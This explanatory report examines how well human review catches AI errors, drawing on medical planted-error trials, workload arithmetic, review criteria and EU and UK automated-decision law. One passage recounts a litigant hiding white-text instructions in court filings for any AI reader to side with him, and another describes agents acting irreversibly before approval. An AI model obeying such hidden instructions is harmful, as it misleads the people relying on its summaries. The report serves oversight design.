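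Laestadius and Campos-Castillo also worry that someone who feels isolated may find it painful to hear that their one source of support isn't a person, and that in extreme cases a reminder could contribute to suicidal thoughts. They don't oppose all reminders, and they expect less risk in less emotional conversations. They want research into when chatbots should give reminders and when they shouldn't.

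The argument that reminders may not work is better supported than the argument that they cause harm. If users already know that a chatbot isn't human, repeating the fact gives them no new information, although a reminder might still usefully interrupt a long conversation. The evidence of harm is more indirect. It consists of research on people who feel both comforted and saddened by AI companions, and the final message of a young person who wanted to join a chatbot in its reality, neither of which shows what effect a reminder had. This uncertainty is a good reason to test the timing and wording of reminders, but it doesn't establish that users would be safer without them.

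## How often do human reviewers catch AI errors?

Human review assigns someone to check the AI's answer, whereas a warning leaves the checking to the reader. An HR officer reviewing the assistant's answer about leave may still miss the mistake. Most research on whether reviewers catch AI errors comes from medicine, where researchers often plant errors in AI output and record how doctors respond.

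The experiment closest to office work is a 2025 study by Biro and colleagues, summarised in PcMed Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Twenty primary care physicians each reviewed AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages and could edit the drafts before "sending" them. Four drafts contained factual errors or harmful omissions. On average the physicians missed two-thirds of these, and only one physician dealt with all four. Ninety per cent of the physicians agreed that the drafts were trustworthy.

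Physicians sent 35 to 45 per cent of the flawed drafts unedited, according to Epocrates, a medical reference service. About two-thirds of the flawed drafts still contained the error when sent, so physicians must often have edited a draft and left the error in. An organisation that judges its reviewers by how often they change something would count those cases as successful reviews.

Training people to evaluate AI output doesn't remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course on using AI critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult advice from GPT-4o. Half had access to the model's normal advice. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the advice on three cases. About 70 per cent of participants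 consulted the advice, according to the research digest NEJM Clinician.

Physicians with normal advice scored 84.9 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, and those with flawed advice scored 73.3 per cent. The leading diagnosis was correct in 90.5 per cent of cases for the first group and 76.1 per cent for the second. These averages include three cases on which both groups had normal advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the physicians with flawed advice got the other three right about 62 per cent of the time, so they probably avoided the planted error more often than not. Some may have avoided it because they never opened the advice. The gap between the groups also overstates the harm from bad advice, because the comparison group had good advice on the same cases. No group worked without AI, so the trial can't show how much of the gap came from being misled and how much from missing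 out on good advice.

Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, gave 25 exam questions to 111 medical students who had not yet started their main clinical training and so had much less knowledge to draw on. A news report by Solan (2026) gives the results. Students answered 21 per cent of the questions correctly with no explanation, 23 per cent with correct AI explanations and 9 per cent with misleading ones. The misleading explanations raised their confidence as much as the correct ones did. Students who read them chose the wrong answer that the explanation promoted on about 64 per cent of questions, compared with 20 per cent for students with no explanation.

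A score of 21 per cent is close to guessing if each question had five options, so these students had almost no way to catch an error. Oddly, they followed misleading explanations readily but gained little from correct ones, although uncritical readers should have followed both. The questions or the explanations may have caused this, so I would not generalise from the 9 per cent.

### The 7 per cent figure from pathology

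*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) reports a much lower rate of automation bias, about 7 per cent, but it measures something different. The researchers asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate beside each image. Some genetic tests need a sample with at least 25 per cent tumour cells, so the researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of that threshold. In 38 of the 560 AI-assisted estimates, both the AI and the expert were wrong, although the expert had been correct without the AI.

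The 560 estimates include all those on which the AI was right, so experts did not necessarily catch 93 per cent of its errors. The choice of denominator makes a large difference. In the CORA study, for example, physicians gave up 17 correct answers after seeing wrong advice, which was 35 per cent of the cases in which this could have happened but only 2 per cent of all their decisions.

Some of the 38 changes may have been unrelated to the AI, since people who judge the same image twice don't always give the same answer. A group that repeated the task without AI would have shown how often this happens.

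The AI also helped experts correct 29 estimates that had been on the wrong side of the line. That is fewer than 38, but on average the experts' estimates moved closer to the true percentage. Whether the AI improved their work therefore depends on whether the exact percentage or the 25 per cent line matters more to the patient.

### Why the rates differ

Knowledge of the subject helps reviewers catch AI errors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to establish the system's credibility. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

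| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups of radiologists performed almost identically when the AI's suggestions were right, so an organisation couldn't tell from ordinary cases which of its reviewers would catch an error. When the suggestions were wrong, even the very experienced radiologists got most of the cases wrong.

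In a 2026 study by Xu and colleagues, nearly 800 people assessed skin conditions with AI, and wrong advice affected physicians less than laypeople. According to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, a fluent explanation improved laypeople's accuracy by about 13 per cent when the AI was right and reduced it by about 21 per cent when the AI was wrong. Physicians' accuracy stayed steady even with bad advice, while medical students deferred to it more than physicians did. Xu interprets this to mean that experts can test an explanation against what they already know, but novices may treat the explanation itself as evidence.

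Biro's physicians were also qualified, but they missed most of the errors, and the task may explain why. Making a diagnosis requires working through the case, whereas someone editing a finished draft can read it for tone and general sense without working out the right answer. Omissions are especially easy to miss because there is no wrong sentence to notice. An HR officer approving a reply about leave is doing the same kind of work as Biro's physicians.

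Evidence is mixed on whether reviewers should make their own judgment before seeing the AI's. Xu and colleagues found that seeing the AI's suggestion first made people, including physicians, more likely to defer to it. But *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) found no clear overall difference between clinicians who saw an AI's analysis before giving their own and those who saw it afterwards. Clinicians who saw the AI's analysis first did 8.9 percentage points better on the final diagnosis and next steps.

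These findings are compatible. The AI in Everett's study scored higher than unaided clinicians, so deferring to it usually helped, but deferring does harm when the advice is wrong. If the purpose of review is to catch errors, it makes sense for reviewers to form their own judgment before seeing the AI's output. This is harder when the output is a draft, because answering every question independently would use up most of the time the draft was meant to save. An HR officer could instead work out only the number of weeks before opening the AI's reply.

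Rosbach's experts gave up a correct judgement for a wrong one no more often under time pressure. They judged half of the images with a ten-second countdown, and this happened 19 times with the countdown and 19 times without it. These errors were larger under time pressure, averaging 28 percentage points compared with 19, but with so few cases the difference could be chance. The evidence is stronger that the experts gave the AI's estimates more weight when time was short (p = 0.017). Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge that a countdown is a poor imitation of a long queue at the end of the day.

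### Whether review improves on the AI alone

People who use AI can fail to catch some of its errors and still do better than they would without it. In *Real-life benefit of artificial intelligence-based fracture detection in a pediatric emergency department*, AI led inexperienced doctors to correct a wrong diagnosis in 4.1 per cent of cases and to abandon a right one in 1.5 per cent. This was a net gain of 2.6 percentage points, and the number of fractures they missed fell from 129 to 100.

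The same is true across many kinds of work. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments, mostly on AI that predates today's chatbots. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), by the same team, repeated the exercise for generative AI with results from 420 papers. The figures below are differences in performance, measured in standard deviations.

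| Comparison | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| People with AI against people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| People with AI against whichever was better alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

The first row supports giving staff AI to work with. But an organisation deciding whether to add a reviewer to its existing AI output needs to compare output that a person has checked with the same output unchecked. For that comparison, what matters most is whether the person or the AI is better at the task. In the 2024 analysis, the combination beat both by 0.46 when people were better than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better.

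The experiment by Cabrera and colleagues with fake hotel reviews and birds contains an example of each.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI. If so, an officer who knows the leave rules well would improve the assistant's answers, but one who knows them less well than the assistant might replace right answers with wrong ones.

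Medical trials with language models fit this pattern, with exceptions. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues randomly gave some of 50 physicians access to a model. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, those with access scored 76 per cent and those without scored 74, while the model alone scored 16 points more than the physicians without it. Everett and colleagues later tested a system that compared the clinician's reasoning with its own and pointed out disagreements. Clinicians scored 75 per cent without it and 82 or 85 per cent with it, depending on whether the clinician or the AI went first. The scores with it were not significantly different from the 87 per cent the AI scored alone. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, students with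 a model outperformed both unaided students and the model alone.

Organisations may still have good reason to keep the reviewer when the model scores higher. Average scores usually treat all errors as equally serious, and a reviewer who lowers the average slightly may still prevent the worst errors. Reviewers at work can also know things missing from the prompt, such as how the employer counts the leave year. The 2026 analysis also has weaknesses. Only 171 of its 1,955 results include a test of the AI alone, and AI agents selected the papers and extracted the numbers, with the researchers checking small samples.

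### More output than anyone has time to check

So far this section has assumed that reviewers have time to check everything thoroughly. Suppose instead that an HR assistant drafts 400 replies a week, of which 20 (5 per cent) are wrong, and reviewers can check only 120 thoroughly and must skim the other 280. A thorough check catches 80 per cent of errors and a skim 20 per cent.

| | Replies | Errors among them | Errors caught |
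|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough check | 120 | 6 | 4.8 |
| Skim | 280 | 14 | 2.8 |
| Total | 400 | 20 | 7.6 |

The employer could truthfully claim that staff review all of the assistant's answers, but review catches only 38 per cent of the errors, so 12.4 of the 20 still go out.

Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, expresses the limit on human review as V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of outputs, L is the time needed to review one properly and C is the reviewers' available time. If a thorough check takes ten minutes, 400 checks a week take about 67 hours and 120 take 20 hours. When V × L exceeds C, some outputs go unchecked or all of them get a shallower check. Naito cites evidence that patent examiners whose promotion left them less time per application searched less and granted more patents, and that the patents they granted were less likely to be valid.

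Reviewer overload can also be hard to notice. If p is the share of outputs that are wrong and d is the share of errors that reviewers detect, the organisation sees V × p × d errors and misses V × p × (1 − d). In the example, it sees 7.6. If reviewers get busier and d falls, the organisation records fewer errors, and a manager could easily take this to mean that the assistant is improving.

Hiring more reviewers helps for a while. Naito shows mathematically that if the reviewing load grows by a fixed percentage each year and capacity grows by a fixed amount, the load must eventually exceed capacity. At 30 per cent growth, doubling a fixed capacity delays the shortfall by 2.6 years, though the growth rates are assumptions. Naito proposes limiting how much material enters review. The argument concerns places where anyone can submit material, such as courts, patent offices and scientific journals.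 An employer has more control, because it can decide which questions its AI assistant answers.

Organisations sometimes add to reviewers' workload unnecessarily. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) describes a New York health system whose AI drafted a reply to every patient message, including the 80 per cent that received no response. Staff used only 19.4 per cent of the drafts. Drafting fewer replies would have freed reviewers' time without making patients worse off.

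The HR team could also catch more errors in the same hours by choosing which replies to check. If the 120 replies it checked contained 12 of the 20 errors instead of six, it would catch 11.2 errors a week rather than 7.6. Some evidence suggests that reviewers benefit from guidance on what to check. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports that giving physicians accuracy ratings for each case, together with a note on ChatGPT's general accuracy, raised their scores by 7.6 points. The researchers derived the ratings from three other models.

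### Two safeguards that miss the same errors

Organisations often respond to an unreliable check by adding another. How much the second check helps depends on whether it misses the same errors as the first. Suppose there are 20 errors and each check misses half of them. If their misses are independent, the second check catches, on average, five of the ten errors the first missed, so a quarter get through. If both miss the same ten because those errors look plausible, half still get through. In the best case, each check catches every error the other misses, and none get through.

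The value of a second check depends on how many errors it catches that the first one missed, which may be far fewer than it would catch as the only check. Two HR officers with the same training are likely to find the same mistakes convincing. The second may also read less carefully after seeing that the first has approved the reply.

An AI check is not necessarily independent either. In Everett's trial, the AI was supposed to analyse each case separately from the clinician. In a sample of cases, its output included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses 3 per cent of the time when it went first, and 48 per cent of the time when the clinician entered them first. Everett and colleagues interpret this as the AI anchoring on the clinician's input, so that part of its apparent agreement was repetition. Using a different model doesn't guarantee independence, since models from different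 companies can make similar errors, as Vaccaro and colleagues note about the AI that audited their own analysis.

An organisation can measure how many errors two safeguards both miss by planting known errors in a batch of outputs and applying each safeguard to the batch separately. The safeguards are more likely to catch different errors if they work differently, for example if an officer reads the reply while software compares every number in it with the handbook.

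### What better models change

Using a better model can reduce errors more than human review does. In the HR example, 12.4 of the 400 replies sent each week (3.1 per cent) are still wrong after review. A model that was wrong 2 per cent of the time would send out fewer errors even without review. Weaker review is therefore not in itself a reason to prefer a worse model.

The gain can disappear if people use the better model more. If the error rate halves to 2.5 per cent but the number of replies doubles to 800, there are still 20 errors. The reviewers still have time for only 120 thorough checks. Even if they manage to skim all the other replies, they catch 5.8 errors and 14.2 go out, compared with 12.4 before.

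Reviewers may also become less vigilant. Naito cites earlier research showing that people check less when errors are rare and miss a disproportionate share of the errors that remain. A reviewer who makes 120 thorough checks a week would encounter about six errors at a 5 per cent error rate, but only about one a fortnight at 0.5 per cent. Someone who has found nothing for ten days has good reason to read faster. The remaining errors may also be subtler, and participants in Nahar's experiment recognised far fewer subtle fabrications than obvious ones.

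The planted-error trials can't show how large this effect is. At least a fifth of the AI outputs were wrong in Biro's experiment, Dratsch's experiment and the flawed-advice group of the Pakistan trial, so participants had more reason to be suspicious than someone reviewing a good assistant's output. Catch rates at work could be lower, although real consequences might also make people more careful. An employer could measure its own catch rate by occasionally adding a known error to the review queue and removing it before the output is used.

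Reviewing is even harder when the AI is an agent, a system that carries out a series of steps rather than producing one answer. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe people who approve so many requests from an agent that they stop paying attention to them. The record of the agent's work is often too long to read, so people rely on shortcuts. Experienced programmers, for instance, treat an agent's plan as a reliable account of what it will do, and assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. Checking the finished work may also come too late, because the agent could already have deleted a file or sent a payment.

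Mitchell and colleagues argue that long use of AI erodes the skills that oversight needs. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge raised the same worry about industrial automation in 1983. Their position paper draws on other people's research, so it can't establish how quickly this happens with agents. The officer in the leave example thought 24 weeks sounded high because they had spent years answering such questions. A successor who has only ever approved the assistant's drafts might not have that instinct. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers, training them to notice fatigue and preserving their skills. For an HR team, that could mean answering some questions without the assistant.

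## Can review work without criteria?

In the experiments on human reviewers, the errors were known in advance. Biro's team knew which drafts contained errors, so they could count how many each physician missed. An office doesn't have this information, so if the policy is that "a manager reviews the AI summary", the manager has to decide what counts as an error as well as find it. Review criteria state in advance what makes an output acceptable and what the reviewer must check.

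### A risk score and a page of analysis

Reviewers of older kinds of AI had a clearer job. Suppose a police force uses a model that estimates how likely someone is to reoffend. Its developers built it for that one task and tested it on past cases, so an officer can find out how often its scores are wrong. As Relins and Birks describe the division of labour, the model produces the score, and the officer adds information the model lacks, weighs its known strengths and weaknesses, and takes responsibility for the decision.

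A language model asked about the same person writes a page of analysis. Nobody has defined what a correct page would be, and many versions would be equally valid. A page can also mislead even if every sentence in it is true, by omitting a relevant fact, overemphasising a minor one or drawing a conclusion that doesn't follow. Computer code is easier to test than prose, but a 2025 study cited by Relins and Birks found that AI-written code that passed automatic tests was still frequently unfit for use.

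People do not necessarily review scores well. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, cites research in which London police using live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct at three times the true rate. Researchers could measure that failure because each match was either right or wrong. But an organisation that reviews prose without criteria may never learn that its review is failing.

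### Standards that move

A manager who has to check that a summary is "good" must decide what "good" means, and another manager may decide differently. One might reject a leave summary for its cold tone, and the other because it leaves out the return date.

Official guidance can be just as vague. The Government of British Columbia's *How to review generative AI outputs* first asks staff whether an output is coherent, has the right level of detail and uses a suitable tone. The answer about 24 weeks of leave would pass all three checks. The guide is much more useful where it lists details to check against primary sources, such as dates, numbers, laws, quotations and citations. A reviewer who follows that list has to look up the 24 weeks whether or not the number seems odd.

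Omissions are harder to cover. The guide includes a check that the output answers the question in full, but reviewers can judge this only if they know what a full answer contains. A summary that leaves out an employee's four weeks of leave in March looks complete to anyone who hasn't read the file.

Writing good criteria before seeing any outputs is difficult too. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine professionals who work with language models use a tool for writing automatic checks. The model's task was to pick out the names of people, companies and other entities in 100 tweets. Participants chose criteria, marked outputs as good or bad, then saw how well the automatic checks agreed with their marks.

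The participants' criteria changed as they worked, which the researchers call criteria drift. Two participants began with the rule that everything the model extracted had to be a proper noun. After seeing more outputs, they wanted to require only that most of the extracted items were proper nouns. Five participants wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and several realised they needed to change earlier marks. One participant twice marked an output as bad without believing it was, to stay consistent with previous marks.

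Participants also interpreted the same criterion differently. All nine participants wanted no hashtags in the results. When a tweet contained "#Nike", one wanted the model to leave out Nike altogether, while another wanted it to keep the name and drop the symbol. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," a participant said of the hashtag rule.

This was a small study of people setting standards for an unfamiliar task, so it can't show how much standards drift in an HR department with settled rules. It does suggest a sensible order of work, in which the HR team marks a batch of old outputs first (one participant recommended at least 20), writes the criteria, and then keeps them fixed for a while. Adding a rule after finding a new kind of error improves the standard, but loosening a rule because the model keeps breaking it may only lower the standard to what the model can manage. Loosening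 might be harmless for a rule about proper nouns but not for one about the number of weeks someone can take off work. The team should also revisit the criteria whenever the model changes, because a new model can make new kinds of mistakes.

### Does checking an analysis mean redoing it?

Relins and Birks think the problem goes deeper than missing criteria. They call human review "conceptually incoherent" for many of the tasks that organisations want to give language models. Their argument has five steps:

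1. A language model doesn't give the reviewer a score to weigh. It writes the analysis that the reviewer would otherwise have written.
2. To find an error in an analysis, the reviewer must already know the right analysis or work it out independently.
3. A reviewer who already knows it had no need of the model.
4. A reviewer who works it out has repeated the task that the model was supposed to take over.
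5. Proper review therefore uses up the time that the model saved, and an organisation can keep the full saving only by relaxing the review. The promised productivity and the promised safety exclude each other.

The second step is too strong, because checking something is often much quicker than producing it. Finding a useful court judgment can take hours, but confirming that it exists takes a minute. Searching a document for a quotation or adding up a column of figures is also quick. A reviewer can also reject an analysis without knowing the right one, since a single serious error is enough. Approving it is harder, because the reviewer has to rule out every serious error, including omissions.

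The third step overlooks the work of writing. An HR officer who knows the leave rules by heart still has to write the letter. Let D be the time needed to work out the content and W the time needed to write it up. With an AI draft, the officer instead spends R minutes reading and C minutes checking the content. Leaving aside corrections, the time saved is:

(D + W) − (R + C)

Relins and Birks in effect assume that C is as large as D, so the saving is only W − R. The invented figures below show how much the saving depends on the task.

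| Minutes | Leave letter | Summary of a long safeguarding file |
|---|---|---|
| Work out the content (D) | 10 | 90 |
| Write it up (W) | 20 | 20 |
| Read the AI draft (R) | 3 | 5 |
| Check the content (C) | 5 | 90 |
| Saved with a full check | 22 of 30 | 15 of 110 |
| Saved with no check | 27 of 30 | 105 of 110 |

A full check takes up five of the 27 minutes saved on the letter, but 90 of the 105 saved on the safeguarding file, because the reviewer has to read the file to find out what the summary leaves out. An organisation that bought the tool so that nobody would have to read such files can't also have a reviewer who would notice a missing fact. Checking can even take longer than the time saved. In *If your AI risk register says ‘human review’, send it back*, Hopkins, a British public-sector practitioner with a background in investigations, gives the example of a tool that saves ten minutes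 of drafting but whose output takes an experienced colleague fifteen minutes to check. Hopkins thinks this may still be worthwhile, provided the organisation can see who is doing the extra work.

Sampling also reduces the time spent on checking. Suppose an HR team checks 60 randomly chosen replies out of 400 and finds no errors. If 5 per cent of all replies were wrong, a sample of 60 would contain no errors only about one time in 20, so the true rate is probably lower. Relins and Birks are right that nobody can calculate one error rate for everything a language model might write. But an employer can measure how often the assistant wrongly answers "How many weeks of protected leave does this employee have left?", because that question has a correct answer, even if the reply contains a lot of other text.

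Checking a sample of replies is better for measuring quality than for protecting people. Even at an error rate of 3 per cent, 12 of the 400 replies would be wrong, and most of those would be among the 340 that nobody checked. The measured rate also applies only to that model and that kind of question. The team could check every reply about combining two types of leave and sample the rest.

The argument therefore applies to some tasks much more than others.

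| Task | What a proper check requires | How far the argument applies |
|---|---|---|
| Citing a case or quoting a policy | Finding the passage and reading around it | Very little |
| Calculating a leave balance | Redoing the sum from the leave record | Very little |
| Drafting a letter about familiar rules | Comparing it with the written rule | Slightly |
| Summarising a long file | Reading the file | Mostly |
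| Judging the risk to a child from conflicting reports | Weighing all the evidence again | Almost completely |

Relins and Birks write about policing, and their argument is strong there, where the tasks at the bottom of the table are common and matter most. An organisation could still use a model for such work by asking it to list the relevant passages with page numbers and leaving the assessment to a person. The list makes the file quicker to read, but the reviewer would still have to check the other pages for anything the list leaves out.

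### Turning "a manager reviews the summary" into criteria

Suppose an employer asks its AI assistant to summarise an employee's leave file, and a director uses the summary to decide on the request. The short file contains the request, a doctor's certificate, a record of earlier leave and a few emails. The employer's policy requires only that a manager review the summary first. The manager could use the following criteria.

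| Question | Written criterion |
|---|---|
| Which facts must the manager trace? | The start date, the weeks requested, the leave already taken and the weeks remaining. The manager notes the page or legal provision that supports each one. |
| What must the summary include? | How the employer counts the leave year, any state law or company policy that adds to the federal 12 weeks, and anything in the file that the employee disputes. |
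| When must the manager reject it? | When a traced fact differs from its source, a required item is missing, or the total exceeds 12 weeks with no stated basis. |
| How much time does the manager have? | Fifteen minutes. A summary that the manager hasn't finished checking goes back in the queue. |
| Who can stop it? | The manager, without the director's agreement. |
| What does the approval cover? | One numbered version. Any later edit cancels the approval. |

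If the summary gives a figure of 24 weeks, the manager has to look for its source and rejects the summary unless it shows where the weeks beyond the statutory 12 come from. The manager can do this without the HR officer's sense that 24 weeks is high.

The staff handbook may already contain the assistant's mistake, so the manager should check legal entitlements against the statute or the regulator's own guidance. Hopkins describes an American case, *Arbuckle v Tanner*, in which AI-generated court transcripts carried the name, registration number and signature of a real transcriber who had not made them. The opposing lawyers obtained an independent transcript, found 39 discrepancies and contacted the transcriber. They probably would not have discovered that the transcripts were false just by reading them more carefully.

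The manager also needs to see all of the model's input. In another case Hopkins describes, a man representing himself hid white text on a white background in his court filings, mostly instructions for any AI reading them to agree with him. The court wasn't using AI to decide the matter, so the trick failed. If an employer feeds outside documents into its assistant, a reviewer who opens the same documents on screen could miss hidden instructions that changed the summary.

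Asking for page numbers makes the criteria harder to ignore than tick boxes do. A manager can tick "figures checked" without opening the file, but a false page number is easy to expose later. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) similarly recommends that people who make high-stakes decisions with AI justify them in their own words.

Reviewers who work through a list of criteria may pay less attention to errors that aren't on it, so the manager should also look for anything else in the file that might change the director's decision. This is realistic for a short leave file, but not for hundreds of pages reviewed in 15 minutes.

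There is little direct evidence that written criteria help people catch more AI errors. Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *LAAF*, reviewed 122 studies on accountability for language models and found that researchers often invoke human oversight without stating who reviews, on what evidence, or with what authority to overrule. They also found that researchers had argued for most of the proposed mechanisms rather than measured them. Written criteria at least make it possible to test a review, because they specify what the reviewer should have caught.

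### Testing the review

Hopkins would want to know whether reviewers can catch realistic failures under their usual working conditions. Planting errors can test this, and the errors should cover each part of the criteria, including omissions.

If the manager catches 14 of 20 planted errors, the catch rate is 70 per cent, but with so few errors the true rate could plausibly be from about 46 to 88 per cent. The breakdown by type of error may be more informative than the total. If the manager caught nine of ten wrong numbers but only five of ten omissions, the employer would know which part of the review to improve.

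Planted errors test only for mistakes that somebody thought of. To find others, a second person can check a random selection of approved summaries against the files, without seeing the first manager's notes. The system's records can also show how long approvals take. If a proper check takes about 15 minutes and most approvals arrive within a minute, the manager isn't doing the check.

A reviewer's rejection rate is a poor measure of review quality. Green notes that some European and British guidance treats agreeing with the algorithm too often as a sign that the decision is really automated. The concern is reasonable, but a manager could pass such a test by rejecting one summary in ten at random. Also, a careful reviewer of a very accurate system should rarely disagree with it.

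Even a successful review can fail to protect anyone if the wrong version is sent. In *JMOR Properties v Artist Alley Townhomes*, a Florida lawyer told an appeal court that he had found invented authorities in an AI-generated draft and had prepared a corrected version, but the uncorrected draft reached the court. Hopkins concludes that approval should apply to a specific version, so that any later change is visible. An office's system could block the sending of any file whose version number differs from the one the manager approved.

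### Legal standards for reviewers

European law requires human involvement in some uses of AI, but it covers the reviewer's position in more detail than what to check. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. Overseers should be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, and override or stop the system. The Article doesn't list the facts a reviewer must trace in a particular output.

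Article 14 doesn't apply yet. The EU postponed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as National Law Review reports. These systems include some used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, the duties apply from 2 August 2028.

Since 2018, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has restricted decisions about people that rest "solely" on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) lists three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene.

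Adding a nominal human reviewer doesn't exempt a decision from Article 22 of the GDPR. EU data protection authorities advised in 2017 that human involvement must be meaningful. In 2023 the EU's highest court went further, ruling in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. An AI summary that a director almost always follows might raise the same issue, although the case concerned a numerical score.

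The largest recent penalty doesn't help to define meaningful review, because there was no review. *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €825 million in August 2026 over automatic deactivations of drivers' accounts, following complaints from 171 French drivers. The investigation covered 2018 to 2022, and *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (Rijo, 2026) reports that no human had reviewed the deactivations. Uber has appealed.

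The UK has loosened its version of the rule. Since 5 February 2026, organisations have been able to make significant decisions automatically if they provide safeguards, with tighter limits on decisions that use sensitive data such as health information. Meaningful human involvement still matters, because the new rules apply only to decisions made without it.

The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, gives the most detailed description of that involvement. According to ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance on automated decision-making, the reviewer should:

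- assess the decision at a point where this can affect the outcome;
- be able to influence the outcome;
- have the authority to change the decision;
- have the training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks;
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

The reviewer should do this for every decision about a person, before it takes effect, and the organisation should record how. Under the draft guidance, ad hoc spot checks aren't enough, because some decisions would go unchecked. An employer can therefore use sampling to measure how well its assistant works, but not to show that a person was involved in each significant decision. The guidance isn't final. In November, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described the regulator's guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming.

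The ICO's fifth requirement raises the same problem that Relins and Birks identified. One of the ICO's examples of meaningful involvement is an HR manager who warns an employee about lateness after reviewing data from the clocking-in system. That data is quick to check. If a language model had summarised a long disciplinary file, the manager would have to go back to the file to consider the same data as the model, and would lose most of the time the summary saved.

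### Responsibility without control

Green surveyed 41 policies and official documents from around the world on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict fully automated decisions, 14 emphasise human discretion and seven call for "meaningful" human input. None of the seven defines "meaningful" precisely, but they suggest that reviewers should be able to overrule the algorithm, understand how it works and avoid depending on it. Green argues that being able to overrule or understand an algorithm doesn't reliably improve decisions, and that avoiding dependence on it is very hard. People often overrule algorithms when they shouldn't, explanations can increase trust in wrong recommendations, and automation bias persists after training.

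Green's evidence mostly concerns predictive tools from before ChatGPT, and not all of it is negative. Staff who used a child-welfare algorithm in Pennsylvania overrode many of its errors. Green also leaves open whether better-designed oversight would improve results, and sees promise in structuring the review and asking people for their own judgement first.

Green also argues that a weak review can be worse than none, because it makes people comfortable with a tool they would otherwise reject. In *State v. Loomis*, Wisconsin's highest court let judges use a risk score in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld the sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that this is contradictory, because a score can't improve sentencing, and so has no use, unless it changes some sentences. The court relied on the judge's discretion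 to make up for doubts about the tool instead of asking whether the tool was good enough to use.

A reviewer can also draw blame away from the people who chose the system. Detroit police arrested an innocent man after a false facial recognition match. The technology companies blamed the human operators, and so did the police chief, who said, "What failed was a horrible investigation." The chief had also admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. The officers should have investigated properly, but they hadn't chosen to buy a system with that error rate.

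*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) gives this pattern its name. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In an automated system, the nearest person can absorb the blame, protecting the system's reputation, even if they had little control over what happened. Memex's *Moral crumple zones*, a newspaper column on the idea, mentions operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the pilots of an Air France plane and the safety driver in an Uber car.

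Some people who approve a bad AI output could have checked it. The West Midlands officer who wrote about a football match that never happened, for example, could have looked at a fixture list. A fair test is whether the reviewer had access to the sources, enough time to use them and the power to stop the output. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, warn that oversight creates an illusion of control when it makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so.

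A manager may have to approve 60 leave summaries in an afternoon. Spending 15 minutes on each would take 15 hours, so whoever set the target has already decided that most won't get a proper check. Written criteria can expose this by recording how much time a check needs. They can also make it easier to blame the manager, if the policy allows 15 minutes per summary but the workload allows only two. An audit should therefore look at the workload as well as the manager's errors.

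Green proposes requiring agencies to justify an algorithm in writing, with evidence that any human oversight works, and to obtain public approval before using it. Public approval would be excessive for most AI office assistants, but an employer could adopt the other requirements. Before launch, it would test whether its reviewers catch planted errors. If they missed too many, it would limit what the assistant does instead of adding another approval step.

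## What does fine-tuning on an organisation's style change, and what does it leave alone?

Organisations often fine-tune an assistant to write the way their staff do, and this works well. Depending on the training examples, fine-tuning can also make the model less accurate or less likely to decline questions it can't answer.

### What the training rewards

In supervised fine-tuning, developers take a model that can already write and train it further on example prompts with good answers. The model predicts each example answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The training software scores the predictions with a loss, a number that falls as the predictions improve:

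loss = −Σ log p(next token | prompt, text so far)

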